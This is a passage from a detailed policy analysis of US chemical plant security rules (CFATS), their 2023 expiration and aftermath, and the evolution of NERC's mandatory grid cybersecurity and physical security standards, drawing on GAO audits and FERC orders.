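In July 2015, GAO estimated that the division could approve the remaining plans in 9 to 12 months. The 2014 law had been in force for only seven months, and the faster route had opened only in June. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from the division's own changes, which began before the explosion and before Coburn's report. The leaked memo and the pressure from Congress that followed it probably did more to speed up approvals than the law did. The shorter wait may explain why few companies wanted the faster route, since they could get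 an ordinary plan approved quickly and keep their freedom to choose.

The law's greater contribution was probably stability, because a four-year authorization made it easier to hire specialists or ask companies for long-term investments than it had been under annual renewals.

### Did the program pick the right plants?

A risk-based program can fail by spending its effort on the wrong facilities. Under the department's regulation, risk depended on the consequences of an attack, the likelihood that someone would attempt one, and the site's vulnerability. In 2013, GAO found that the department was not fully assessing any of the three.

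The models' estimates of consequences counted deaths and injuries but not economic damage. The models did not consider the likelihood of an attack for the 90 percent of facilities listed because of the risk of theft. For the rest, they used threat data that was five years old, although the department updated that data every year for another program. Officials told GAO they had not known the data was out of date.

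The models also left out vulnerability. Facilities had answered many questions about their guards, access and computer controls, but officials did not use the answers because they had noticed that companies tended to overstate or understate their weaknesses. The models therefore treated all facilities as equally vulnerable, however well guarded they were.

The department had also made plain errors. After contractors noticed incorrect data in the release model in 2011, it lowered the tier of about 250 facilities and later removed about 100 of them from the program. Another error left population density out of the calculation for about 150 facilities in places such as Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico, though officials expected this to affect only two of them.

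Facilities with toxic chemicals had to report how far a dangerous cloud could travel. In 2015, GAO recalculated this distance for a random sample of 475 of the 36,811 facilities. It estimated that about 4,200 of all the facilities (between about 2,800 and 5,800, given the margin of error) had reported the wrong distance.

The department fixed much of this. In October 2016, it introduced a new survey and began calculating the distances itself. Staff began checking most surveys by hand, and by February 2018 they had rejected 1,956 for errors. Experts from outside the division reviewed the old models, and the department adopted or was adopting 39 of their 44 recommendations. Sandia National Laboratories finished validating the new method in January 2017.

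The new method changed the results considerably. By February 2018, the department had used it on 29,195 facilities and rated 3,500 of them high-risk.

| Result under the new method | Facilities |
|---|---|
| New to the program and high-risk | 265 |
| Previously not high-risk, now high-risk | 889 |
| Previously high-risk, moved to a different tier | 1,345 |
| Previously high-risk, stayed in the same tier | About 1,000 |
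| Previously high-risk, no longer high-risk | 430 |

The fourth row comes from subtracting the first three from 3,500. Of the roughly 2,800 facilities that had a tier before, almost two-thirds changed tiers or dropped out. Although some had changed their chemicals in the meantime, better estimates of harm were one of the main reasons, which suggests that for about a decade the department had been giving many facilities the wrong amount of attention. A poor model may have exempted hundreds of the 889 from the security requirements.

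Congress had exempted some facilities from the program, and no model could correct for that. In a January 2021 audit, GAO counted about 150,000 public water systems and more than 25,000 wastewater plants outside the program. Most were presumably too small to matter, but some stored large amounts of chlorine. EPA safety rules and a water law aligned with more than half of the program's 18 standards, but they did not cover background checks. The department told GAO that in most cases these plants did not have to match their security to their risk.

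### Inspections and penalties

Inspectors could not check whether a plant was following its plan until the department had approved the plan, so compliance inspections began late and then quickly became more frequent.

| Fiscal year | Compliance inspections |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 50 |
| 2015 | 155 |
| 2016 | 1,052 |
| 2017 | 1,571 |
| 2018 (through May) | 725 |

GAO staff accompanied inspectors on two visits. At one, the inspectors read the emergency plan and asked the local fire and police departments whether they had received it. At the other, they looked for breaks in the fences, tested whether key cards kept unauthorized people out of the building with the chemicals, and asked for a demonstration of how deliveries worked. These checks were much more demanding than the Security Code's.

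The 3,553 inspections led to only two formal orders to correct a problem, both at Tier 4 facilities. One facility's plan described a chain-link fence and an alarm on the gate to a secure cage, but inspectors found neither. At the other, inspectors could not confirm that the intrusion detector worked, and a non-employee might have had access to the chemicals without a proper background check. Both facilities fixed the problems.

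Separately, from fiscal year 2015 to 2018, the department issued five orders to four facilities for failing to file a survey or an acceptable plan. The penalties totaled $38,691.88, less than a quarter of what Baltimore Gas & Electric had paid for a violation involving one tree.

Officials attributed the small number of orders to their cooperative approach. Inspectors called before a visit, helped with plans and gave companies a chance to fix problems. The newest GAO audit, published in September 2026, partly supports this explanation. Officials recalled that inspections had turned up unmonitored intrusion detectors, mislabeled and poorly controlled chemicals, and missing background checks, some of which companies had to fix on the spot. The two formal orders are therefore not a full count of the problems inspectors found. But nobody has published a count of the informal corrections, so outsiders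 cannot tell whether most plants were complying or inspectors were lenient.

Companies generally liked the approach. In 2018, 7 of the 11 trade associations that GAO interviewed said the inspection process had improved. Three complained that inspectors applied the standards inconsistently, and the department replied that different plants needed different measures. Under a results-based rule, inspectors can be inconsistent even when plants do need different measures, so a company that receives stricter advice than a competitor cannot easily tell whether its risk is higher or its inspector is stricter.

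### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity was the eighth of the 18 standards. An attacker who broke into a plant's control system could release a chemical without entering the site. The department published its guidance on preventing this in May 2009. The guidance was seven pages long and gave a broad overview of subjects such as security policy and access control, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2020).

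In May 2020, GAO found that the department had not updated the guidance, which was meant to help about 3,300 facilities, in more than ten years. Many industrial systems became far more connected in that time. GAO also found that the department's cybersecurity training for inspectors did not follow some key training practices. GAO made six recommendations.

Outdated guidance did less damage than an outdated binding rule would have, because the standard itself required a result, which companies could achieve with newer methods. Inspectors could also ask for more than the seven pages of guidance covered. They reviewed a facility's policies, interviewed its staff and verified the measures it had agreed to, according to the full GAO report. But inspectors had to use their own judgment to make up for what the guidance left out, and gaps in their training weakened that judgment. Smaller companies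 without their own specialists probably depended on the guidance most.

### Evidence that risk fell

The best evidence that CFATS reduced danger is that some facilities got rid of their listed chemicals. Officials told GAO in 2012 that the vulnerability assessments had prompted more than 1,600 facilities to do this, which took those facilities out of the program. The division had not yet approved any security plans, so the prospect of regulation was enough to cause the change.

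It also bears on the old argument over safer technology. The department could not order a plant to use less of a chemical, but a company could avoid the cost of compliance by doing so, much as Falkenrath had hoped in 2005. The incentive was weaker than it could have been. In 2012, Scott was still asking the department to explain how it assigned tiers and how a plant could lower its own. A plant could move to a lower tier by cutting its chemicals, but officials did not plan to lower a plant's tier for improving its security.

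The figure of 1,600 comes from the officials who ran the program, and GAO did not report checking it. Some of those companies might have given up the chemicals anyway. Others might have dropped just below the threshold or switched to smaller, more frequent deliveries. The figure also does not measure how dangerous the sites had been. A large plant that stopped storing a toxic gas near a city would count the same as a small one that removed a few containers.

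Facilities that stayed in the program added measures that inspectors could see, such as fences, alarms and access controls. But ACC's members had been adding similar measures since 2002, and by 2012 they reported spending nearly $10 billion on security. Nobody has separated the spending that CFATS caused from what companies would have spent under the code or on their own.

The department also began checking workers and unescorted visitors against the terrorist watchlist in 2015, eight years after it issued the rules. Over the life of the program, it vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list, or about one in 38,000. The checks cost the government about $500,000 a year. Companies could not have run them themselves because they have no access to the watchlist. Being on the list does not mean someone was planning an attack, and the department has not said what happened to the 13. The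 checks may also have discouraged some people from applying, and the count would not include them.

### What the department never measured

The department did not know how much less vulnerable the plants had become. Its first performance measure counted security improvements that companies had planned along with those they had made, until GAO objected in 2015. In 2016, the department began developing a score that compared the security in a facility's first plan with that in its approved plan. GAO pointed out in 2018 that the score still would not measure how much vulnerability fell once the company carried out the plan and inspectors verified it.

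The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to measure this but resisted using numerical scores. According to Chemical Facility Security News (2018), it replied that a scoring system would probably require changes to the regulation and its data tools, would burden both industry and government, and would not produce a better measure. The first two objections were reasonable, but the third is harder to accept. The department had originally set aside vulnerability data because companies' own answers were unreliable. By 2018, however, its inspectors had checked security in person more than 3,500 times, so it could have scored a sample of plants before and after their upgrades without relying on the companies' answers.

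A 2018 bill to renew the program for five years would have required assessments of how the program improved security, according to *Senate Report 115-384*, but it did not become law. It is now largely too late to do those assessments. When GAO tried to examine the program's inspection and enforcement records for its 2026 audit, it found that CISA no longer maintained them well enough to rely on.

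## What happened when the chemical security rules expired?

On July 25, 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 to extend CFATS for two years. The next day, Senator Gary Peters of Michigan, the Democrat who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, asked for unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess* reports that senators were still looking for a deal on July 27, but they finished the annual defense bill and left town until September 5. The program's authority ended on the night of July 27.

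One senator could end the program because Congress had never made it permanent. Congress had extended CFATS four times, once for only 15 months. A House member who spoke for that extension hoped to write a long-term law next, according to a transcript published by Vote Smart. Peters had introduced a five-year extension in June 2023, but he later settled for the House's two-year extension because the deadline was a day away.

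### Paul's case and the replies

In the two senators' exchange, recorded in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), Paul argued that companies had protected dangerous sites before 2001 because owners want to protect their investments and insurers insist on fences. He told a reporter that "nobody will notice" the lapse because companies would not tear down fences they had already built, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*.

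This argument works best for attacks on the plant itself, but most CFATS facilities were in the program because of the risk of theft. In a theft, the owner might lose a few drums of stock, while the people harmed could live in another city, so the owner's self-interest is a much weaker protection.

Paul also said that big companies liked regulation because the cost of compliance kept small companies out of the business. Trade groups representing both large and small companies, including ACC and the National Association of Chemical Distributors, supported the extension. Their support does not refute him, because companies kept out of the industry do not join its trade groups. But Paul gave no figures for how many companies were kept out.

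His claim that GAO had found much of the program "duplicative" was overstated. GAO's January 2021 audit compared CFATS with eight other federal programs and found that six had some requirements that might duplicate CFATS at certain facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. The audit also found possible gaps where Congress had exempted facilities from CFATS.

Paul had a stronger point when he complained that the Senate committee had held no hearing on whether the program worked. The department had never measured how much the program reduced risk. The House committee's Republican chairman, Mark Green, had already asked GAO to study the possible effects of ending CFATS. After Paul's objection, Green told Bloomberg Government, "I guess we'll find out this way."

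Brian Harrell, who had overseen the program at CISA, told HSToday that it was useful but had barely changed since 2007. He said the industry "loves this regulation" because the standards never got tougher and the department almost never fined anyone. He put the program's total cost at $1 billion. His criticism was a reason to revise the program, and CISA was preparing new physical and cybersecurity standards when the authority expired.

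Paul nevertheless offered to let CFATS continue if the Senate attached his bill requiring a "duplication score" for new legislation, which would show whether existing programs already did the same job. Peters' committee had approved that bill, but other committees had concerns about it. Peters refused to tie the program to what he called "a completely unrelated bill", and this failed trade was the immediate cause of the lapse.

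### What stopped

According to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet*, the agency could no longer inspect facilities or require them to report their chemicals and carry out their security plans. It urged them to keep their security measures anyway. The change affected about 3,200 high-risk facilities by CISA's count, or 3,300 by Peters', as well as sites that had not yet bought enough of a listed chemical to have to report it.

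Four months later, CISA's head of chemical security, Murray (2023), in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, estimated what the agency was missing.

| Task | Before the lapse | Murray's estimate for the first four months |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sites with dangerous chemicals | Sites had to report | At least 200 new sites that CISA had not screened |
| Inspecting high-risk sites | About 160 inspections a month, more than a third of which found gaps | Hundreds of gaps not found |
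| Checking people against the terrorist watchlist | About 9,000 names a month | About 36,000 people not checked |

The middle row is the best evidence against Paul's prediction. Many of these companies had been in the program for years, yet inspectors still found something to fix at more than one site in three. The figures are the agency's own, and it published them while asking Congress to bring the program back. Murray did not explain how serious the gaps were.

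Murray also wrote that CISA would "likely" have found someone on the watchlist in those four months. The program had found about one match for every 38,000 people, so 36,000 names would produce about one match on average, which makes her claim reasonable but far from certain. If hiring continued at the same pace, by October 2026 companies would have given about 340,000 people access without a check, and about nine would have been on the list.

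Companies could still run criminal record and credit checks. They could also inspect badges that workers held from other federal programs, but CISA could no longer confirm that a badge was valid.

### The 2024 intrusion

The government still held the sensitive information that companies had submitted. From January 23 to 26, 2024, an intruder had access to part of the online system that stored it, according to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*. The intruder installed a web shell, a tool for running commands remotely, on a device that handled connections to the system, and used the shell several times over two days.

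The system held chemical surveys, vulnerability assessments, security plans and the personal details of workers CISA had vetted. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken data or reached anything beyond the one device. It also said the data was encrypted and the intruder could not have reached the keys. CISA still classified the event as a major incident because of the number of people and organizations potentially at risk.

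CISA sent letters to affected companies on June 20, almost five months later (CISA, 2024). It could not write to the vetted workers because it had never collected their addresses, so it asked their employers to tell them.

The episode supports ACC's old worry that companies' security documents might not stay secret, although nothing in CISA's account suggests that the lapse caused the intrusion. A binding program that collects such documents creates a target, and these documents remained one after the program ended.

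### What remained

CISA's main remaining tool was ChemLock, a free voluntary program it had started as a pilot in 2021. Any facility with dangerous chemicals could ask for an on-site assessment, training, guidance or a practice exercise. CISA moved its roughly 100 chemical inspectors to this work, but Murray wrote that ChemLock was "in no way a replacement" for CFATS. Companies could ignore the advice, and those inclined to neglect security were probably the least likely to ask for it.

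For more than a year after the rules expired, CISA kept most of the staff needed to restart the old program. At the end of September 2024, it had 214 people working on chemical security. A year later, after the new administration's staff cuts, it had 52, GAO found. CISA then ended most on-site ChemLock assessments and stopped its inspectors' outreach to individual facilities.

Companies told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call. One said its CISA contact had once brought together police, firefighters, social services and a railroad after an illegal campfire spread to the plant's fence. Companies also said they had been able to discuss their weaknesses with these contacts without fear of a penalty. This suggests that the mandatory program had supported the voluntary one by paying for inspectors who knew each plant. But much of the damage came from staff cuts that CISA made almost two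 years after the lapse, in chemical security and many other programs.

Other rules continued:

- **Ports.** The Coast Guard still regulates chemical plants at ports. Its inspections of port facilities of all kinds found 888 deficiencies and 83 more serious violations of worker credential rules from fiscal year 2019 through 2024, according to GAO.
- **States.** States remained free to write their own rules, as New Jersey and Maryland had before CFATS. ACC warned that the lapse could lead to a patchwork of federal and state rules.
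- **The industry code.** ACC's members still have to follow its Security Code. Two years after the lapse, ACC's president, Jahn (2025), in *America Can’t Afford Chemical Security Gaps*, wrote that private programs alone could not fill the gap.

### Did plants become less secure?

Nobody knows how many facilities kept up their security. In June 2026, CISA officials told GAO that the agency had not assessed the effects of ending the program. They said the effect was a loss of security measures, but the agency could no longer collect the information needed to measure it. CISA's most recent published assessment of risks to the whole chemical sector dates from 2015. The agency finished drafting a new one in February 2025, then put it on hold while the administration reviewed the policy that had required it.

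The rest of the evidence comes from interviews. A month after the lapse, a security director at Brenntag, a large chemical distributor, said his company would keep its plans but companies under more financial pressure might not (Kinnard and Santana, *The US government is eager to restore powers to keep dangerous chemicals*). In 2025 and 2026, GAO interviewed six companies and three trade associations, and all of them named the loss of watchlist checks as the most significant problem. GAO chose companies that were willing to meet, partly on CISA's advice, so they were probably more interested in security than most.

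The absence of a known disaster since the rules expired is also very little evidence about whether they reduced the risk. Suppose a successful attack or theft would happen about once every 50 years with binding rules and twice as often without them. The chance of three years without one would be 94 percent with the rules and 88 percent without them.

The effects might also take years to appear. Fences last a long time, but alarms need someone to watch them and trained staff eventually leave. Companies may also have kept up their security because they expected Congress to renew the program, and CISA told them it would follow up if that happened. They may therefore maintain better security during a lapse than they would after a permanent repeal.

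The lapse gives clearer evidence on two narrower points. First, companies cannot replace the watchlist checks, however much they care about security. Second, ACC and the distributors kept asking for the program after it stopped costing them anything. That is hard to explain if they supported regulation only to avoid something stricter, though Harrell's view that the rules were cheap and rarely enforced may explain part of their support.

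### Attempts to bring the program back

By the end of 2023, Peters and three other senators from both parties were backing a new push in Congress for renewal, according to the compliance news service 3E. In 2024, Representative Laurel Lee of Florida, who had sponsored the House bill, proposed restoring CFATS through the annual defense bill. None of these efforts revived it.

The politics then became harder. Paul became chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the program in 2025, and President Trump, whose first administration had proposed ending CFATS in 2020, was back in office. His budget request for fiscal year 2026 would have cut 224 chemical security positions and $40 million and phased out the voluntary ChemLock program, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025). Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment* (2026)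 describes a message from a former inspector pointing out the plan to end ChemLock, which the site's writer had hoped would take over some of CFATS's work.

Congress rejected some of the proposed cuts to CISA. Its fiscal 2026 bill gave the agency $2.6 billion, $227 million more than the administration had requested, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That total does not show how much went to chemical security, and money alone could not restore CISA's power to inspect chemical facilities.

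In April 2026, the administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 again proposed ending the chemical inspection program and its 223 positions, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The request would also move the department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, with roughly $300 million, into CISA, according to Nextgov's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026).

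Congress has not yet settled that budget. On September 2, 2026, Trump signed a stopgap law that funds the government until December 11 and extends several expiring programs, including EPA's authority to charge chemical companies certain fees, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Congress could have used the same law to restore CFATS, which it had once renewed through spending bills. On September 8, GAO still described the program as discontinued.

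As a smaller fix, GAO recommended in that report that CISA find a way for companies to have workers checked voluntarily, perhaps through existing programs such as the credential that port workers carry. The Department of Homeland Security refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems, and said that ChemLock and its other help for companies were enough. The 2024 intrusion gives the privacy concern some weight. But ChemLock cannot check anyone against the watchlist, and CISA had already cut most of its on-site visits.

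### Why the grid's rules did not lapse

Section 215 has no expiration date, so the grid's rules stay in force unless both chambers of Congress pass a repeal. A single senator's objection to a repeal would help keep them. The CFATS rules expired because one senator blocked an extension that 409 House members had voted for.

NERC is also funded differently, through charges on electricity users, while CFATS relied on federal employees and annual appropriations. Even if Congress had made CFATS permanent, a president could still have proposed cutting its inspectors, and Congress could have agreed.

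An expiration date can force Congress to look at a program again, and the 2014 renewal did bring changes. The expiration date also helped section 550 pass in 2006. But Harrell complained that Congress kept renewing CFATS unchanged even though everyone agreed it needed modernizing, and that the department then never modernized it. The 2023 deadline led to neither a hearing nor a revision.

Restarting CFATS would now take much more than a vote in Congress, because CISA has lost most of its chemical staff and no longer knows which sites hold dangerous amounts of the listed chemicals. When the program began, the department took more than five years to approve its first security plan. A revived program could reuse the methods developed later, but it would have to find and train many of its inspectors again.

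## Have mandatory standards made the grid more secure?

Unlike CFATS, the grid's binding cybersecurity standards have never lapsed, and NERC has kept revising them since FERC approved the first set in 2008. Many more companies now have real duties under them, and most appear to comply, based on audits. Nobody has directly measured how much harder the standards have made the grid to attack, so their effect on security is less clear.

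### The companies that found nothing critical

The first binding standards left companies to decide which of their facilities were critical. NERC surveyed companies about their choices for the second half of 2008, before compliance audits began. *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (2009), a letter to the industry from NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, reports that only 31 percent of the companies that responded had named a critical asset and 23 percent had named a critical cyber asset.

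These totals did not surprise Assante, since most of the smaller companies on NERC's register owned nothing that deserved the highest priority. He was more concerned about the companies that ran the main equipment. Only 29 percent of generation owners and operators and fewer than 63 percent of transmission owners had identified at least one critical asset.

Assante traced part of the problem to how engineers think about the grid. They design it to survive the sudden loss of any single large component, and by that test few plants or substations are critical. But an intruder could take over all the protective devices in a substation, or in several substations at once, and misuse them instead of just shutting them off. Assante suspected that companies had started by assuming nothing was critical and then added items, and he suggested that they instead presume everything critical and rule items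 out.

The survey cannot show how much of the result came from this habit and how much from companies' wish to avoid the standards' other requirements.

The 29 percent figure may also understate or overstate the share of plants that companies considered critical. FERC (2009) pointed out in a letter that the survey gave a small company the same weight as one with many generating units. If 29 of 100 generating companies owned ten plants each and the other 71 owned one each, the 29 would own about 80 percent of the plants. But the survey counted any company that named at least one critical asset, so a company with ten plants could have listed only one.

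That December, NERC (2009) gave companies a reason to look again for critical assets quickly. If a company named a new critical asset before April 1, 2010, its deadlines for protecting that asset would run from April 1, so naming it sooner would not bring the deadlines forward.

### Fixed criteria

FERC had ordered outside review in 2008. NERC later took a more direct approach and wrote "bright-line criteria", fixed tests that determine whether a facility is critical regardless of its owner's opinion. Such a test might classify every power plant above a stated size as critical. NERC (2011) answered FERC's questions about these criteria, which were part of the fourth version of the standards. The ISO/RTO Council (2011), which represents regional grid operators, supported a uniform system but called the fourth version an "interim step".

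The current standards sort computer systems into high, medium and low impact. Any grid system that meets neither the high nor the medium criteria counts as low-impact and must still have some protection, which is close to the "rule out" approach Assante wanted. FERC counts about 1,673 US companies with duties under the standards, and a company can no longer escape them by deciding that nothing it owns is critical.

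Companies can still put a system in too low a category. After its audits in fiscal year 2025, FERC's staff advised companies to count distributed energy resources (small, scattered power sources) when they rate their control centers, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025). A control center that can switch off a hundred solar farms could matter as much to the grid as one that runs a large plant, even though each farm may matter little on its own. Audits the next year found shared control centers that companies had rated low-impact, and new generators running before their owners had registered them, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026), a consultant's summary.

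### One requirement, from control to penalty

Most of the grid's computer systems are low-impact, and the standards require much less of them. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2019) pointed out that FERC had based the threshold for the full set of requirements on an analysis that ignored coordinated attacks. An attacker could do a lot of damage by hitting many small targets in different places at once, even if each was below the threshold.

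The newest version of the low-impact rule, CIP-003-11, is the response to that problem. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved it on March 19, 2026. Consider a small power plant that its staff can operate from elsewhere over a network. Its owner will have to:

- check the identity of everyone who logs in remotely;
- protect passwords and other login information as they travel over the network;
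- detect malicious traffic going into or out of the plant's control systems.

An earlier version, CIP-003-9, required companies to have ways to identify and cut off outside vendors' remote access, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025). It also required them to detect malicious traffic on vendors' connections, and the new version extends that duty to all traffic.

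The plant's owner must keep documents showing that it complies, which FERC and NERC auditors rely on when they visit, but it does not have to file anything with either body. The standard gives examples of suitable evidence, but the company may choose its own. The owner of the example plant might keep a network diagram, the settings of its login system and a log of alerts. FERC estimates that the paperwork will take each company 154 hours over the first three years, 120 of them on two of the controls.

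If auditors find a violation, NERC can penalize the company under section 215. The size of the penalty depends on how much breaking that requirement endangers the grid and how badly the company missed it. FERC approved ratings for both along with the standard.

Auditors work largely from documents, so they are better at finding missing controls than weak ones. A plant's owner could have software that detects malicious traffic, and the records to prove it, but nobody on staff who understands the alerts.

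Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, raised a related objection while FERC was considering the rule. Haddad called the rule a "detection-only approach". He cited Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies have linked to the Chinese government, as evidence that intruders can stay in a network if defenders detect them but don't respond. Ravnitzky wanted deadlines for responding and limits on how far an intruder could move between systems.

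FERC acknowledged that the rule did not explicitly require a response unless the intrusion disrupted a system, but said that companies already had to have incident response plans and that NERC was working on better guidance. This only partly answers the objection, since a plan without a deadline lets a company respond slowly.

The rule also took more than six and a half years to get from GAO's warning to FERC's approval. GAO published its audit in August 2019, and FERC asked for public comments the following June. A NERC white paper recommended new controls in October 2022, the drafting project began in March 2023, and NERC filed the standard in December 2024.

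### Guns and substations

The physical security standard has a similar gap below its threshold. After gunfire damaged the Metcalf substation in California in 2013, FERC ordered NERC to write the standard. FERC approved the first version, CIP-014-1, in November 2014, according to Troutman Energy Report (2026). It requires transmission owners to identify which of their substations are critical, assess how someone might attack them and write a security plan.

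Under CIP-014, a substation is critical only if losing it could cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures across the network. On December 3, 2022, someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, hitting transformer radiators and circuit breakers. Five undamaged substations also lost power, and about 42,000 customers had no electricity during a cold spell. In November 2022, attackers hit six substations in Oregon and Washington, and five of those attacks disrupted power, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026).

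These were serious local emergencies, but they were far smaller than the cascading blackout of 2003. Attackers can therefore black out a county by damaging substations that the standard was not meant to cover.

FERC responded within two weeks by asking NERC whether the standard should cover more substations, whether the risk assessment needed clearer rules, and whether every transmission substation should have some minimum protection. In April 2023, NERC answered no to covering more substations and to requiring minimum protection at all of them. It argued that a fixed minimum would not be enough against a sophisticated or coordinated attack, and it recommended combining security with spare equipment and faster repairs.

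Spare transformers would help wherever an attacker struck, which is an advantage over guarding individual sites. But NERC's argument against a minimum is weaker for the kind of attacks that had just happened, because a wall that would not stop a trained team might still stop a bullet fired from the road.

NERC did agree that the risk assessment needed improvement. It found that companies were assessing their substations inconsistently, and sometimes less rigorously than they did their other planning, because the standard's wording was too vague. Companies had been using their own methods to decide what was critical, as they had under the first cybersecurity standards.

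The new version, CIP-014-4, requires companies to use a documented method, run computer simulations of how the network would behave after an attack, and take nearby substations into account. According to FERC's *Summaries September 2026 Commission Meeting* (2026), the changes will make assessments more consistent and tighten their schedule. FERC approved the standard on September 10, 2026, but it does not take effect until October 1, 2028, almost six years after the Moore County attack. Ampyx Cyber notes that the standard still sets no minimum protection for substations outside its scope.

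### What audits show

FERC's staff audit some companies each year and publish general lessons. FERC (2024) reported that most of the companies' cybersecurity measures met the mandatory requirements, though the staff also found possible violations and security risks. The staff reached nearly the same conclusion in the 2025 audits. The 2026 audits raised new concerns, including artificial intelligence tools' access to protected systems and affiliates' and vendors' control over groups of generators.

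These results are better than NERC's 2008 survey would have suggested, and they come from the regulator, not the companies. But the audits are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies fell short, how serious the problems were, or whether the same companies had them each year. The public cannot check the auditors' work the way neighbors could see tree branches near a power line.

### Do the standards cover the right things?

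GAO compared the cybersecurity standards with a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This voluntary guidance groups good security practice into five functions. GAO gave the standards mixed ratings on two of the functions, identifying risks and protecting against them.

| How far the standards covered the framework in 2019 | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Fully | Identity checks and access control |
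| Substantially | Risk assessment; procedures for protecting information |
| Partially | Inventory of assets; governance; supply chain risk; staff training; data security; maintenance; protective technology |
| Not at all | Business environment; risk management strategy |

The standards did best in GAO's ratings on keeping unauthorized people out, which has been their main subject since Urgent Action 1200. The two subjects they left out have more to do with how a company sets priorities than with how it blocks intruders. GAO compared documents, so its ratings do not show how secure any utility was, because utilities may have been doing more or less than the standards required.

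FERC agreed with GAO and in 2020 asked for comments on the gaps. It then ordered NERC to require monitoring inside companies' networks. The older rules focused on the network boundary, so an intruder who got past it might move around unseen. NERC submitted the new standard, CIP-015-1, in June 2024, and FERC approved it a year later while ordering more changes, according to NERC's *FERC Orders/Rules 2025* (2025).

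### What researchers found

Aaron Clark-Ginsberg and Rebecca Slayton studied how the standards affected risks to the grid. In a talk on the results, *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks*, Clark-Ginsberg (2019) concluded that the rules had reduced many cybersecurity risks but not all, and might at times have made some worse. He still argued that imperfect regulations could improve how complex industries manage risk.

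Mandatory standards could weaken grid security in some ways and strengthen it in others. Staff who spend time on record-keeping have less time to watch the network. A gap in the first binding definition of a critical cyber asset also gave companies a reason to keep older connections that the rules did not cover. On the other hand, *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026), a review of the field, argues that regular audits impose a discipline that voluntary standards alone do not, even though many of the technical controls are the same.

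A related paper, *Beyond regulatory capture*, uses the history of the standards to question a common criticism of industry-written rules. Critics worry that because regulators depend on industry experts, the rules will serve companies more than the public. The paper argues that people create expertise partly by making and disputing rules, while the criticism assumes that expertise exists before the politics begins.

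The 2009 letter supports both views. Companies benefited from naming few critical assets, as the critics would expect. But Assante was asking engineers to think about deliberate misuse of their equipment, which their training had not prepared them for. Much of the understanding they needed developed as NERC and the companies argued over the standards.

### Why outage records do not help much

Enforceable reliability rules may well have reduced ordinary outages. The most recent sign is a report by FERC, NERC and NERC's regional bodies that the grid came through severe storms in early 2026 without significant disruptions and performed better than in several earlier winters. T&D World's *FERC, NERC Review Finds Bulk-Power System Improvements* (2026) lists NERC's cold-weather standards among the reasons, along with better preparation, earlier commitments from generators and emergency orders from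 the Energy Department. FERC and NERC wrote or approved those standards themselves, and their report did not separate the effect of the standards from that of the other factors.

None of this is much evidence about attackers. In 2019, GAO found no reports that a cyberattack had ever caused a power outage in the United States, although attacks had disrupted grids abroad. If there were no such outages before or after the rules took effect, counting them cannot tell us what the rules achieved. Intruders may also stay in a network for years without causing an outage, and outage records would not include them.

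Physical attacks can cause outages, as one did in Moore County, but the standard covers only the substations whose loss could destabilize the network. A count of all substation attacks would therefore mostly measure what happens at sites without mandatory protection.

The government also lacks a good estimate of how bad a successful cyberattack would be. The Energy Department's risk assessment used a model that covered only part of the grid, as it existed around 1980. GAO recommended a full assessment in 2019, but in March 2026 the department still had no date for issuing the plan that would include it.

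### Cost

FERC estimates that the paperwork for the whole set of CIP standards costs about $64 million a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Cyber Shields for Power Grid Get Routine Three-Year Extension* (2026). That is about $43,000 for each of the 1,492 companies in the estimate. The estimate excludes security equipment and the staff who run it, which probably cost much more.

Small companies have the best case for complaining about cost, because many requirements take about as much work at a small utility as at a large one. For CIP-003-11, FERC counted 406 small companies and estimated that each would spend $33,938, including $19,000 to put the controls in place. FERC concluded that this was not a significant burden.

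The estimate assumes the same paperwork at every company, though an owner of forty small sites would probably spend much more than an owner of one. But the associations representing city utilities, rural cooperatives and independent generators all supported the rule without changes, which suggests that their members found the cost acceptable. Haddad wanted the government to help small utilities through shared security services. FERC refused to recommend a task force on such help because the subject was outside the scope of the rule.

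By a rough calculation, the rule would pay for itself if it slightly lowered the chance of a major blackout. If all 1,673 companies spent what FERC expects a small one to spend, the total would be about $57 million. The lowest estimate of the 2003 blackout's cost to the United States was $4 billion, so the rule would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of one such blackout by about 1.4 percentage points over its lifetime. Larger companies would spend more, so the required reduction would be larger, but probably still small. The evidence does not establish whether the rule lowers the chance at all.

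When FERC suggested ordering NERC to research new threats to low-impact systems, NERC and the utility associations objected that this would duplicate work already under way. FERC dropped the idea after NERC published a plan in January 2026 for revising the cybersecurity standards.

FERC has also tried to make compliance easier. In March 2026, it approved changes that let utilities use virtualization, in which one physical machine does the work of several computers. The changes also reduce paperwork for companies that cannot meet a requirement directly and must protect a system another way. Similar exceptions worried FERC in 2008, and this time it told NERC to oversee them consistently.

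### The rules in late 2026

The most recent changes mostly address small sites, the inside of networks, and the methods companies use to judge their own risks, all of which earlier versions neglected.

| FERC approval | Standard | Main change |
|---|---|---|
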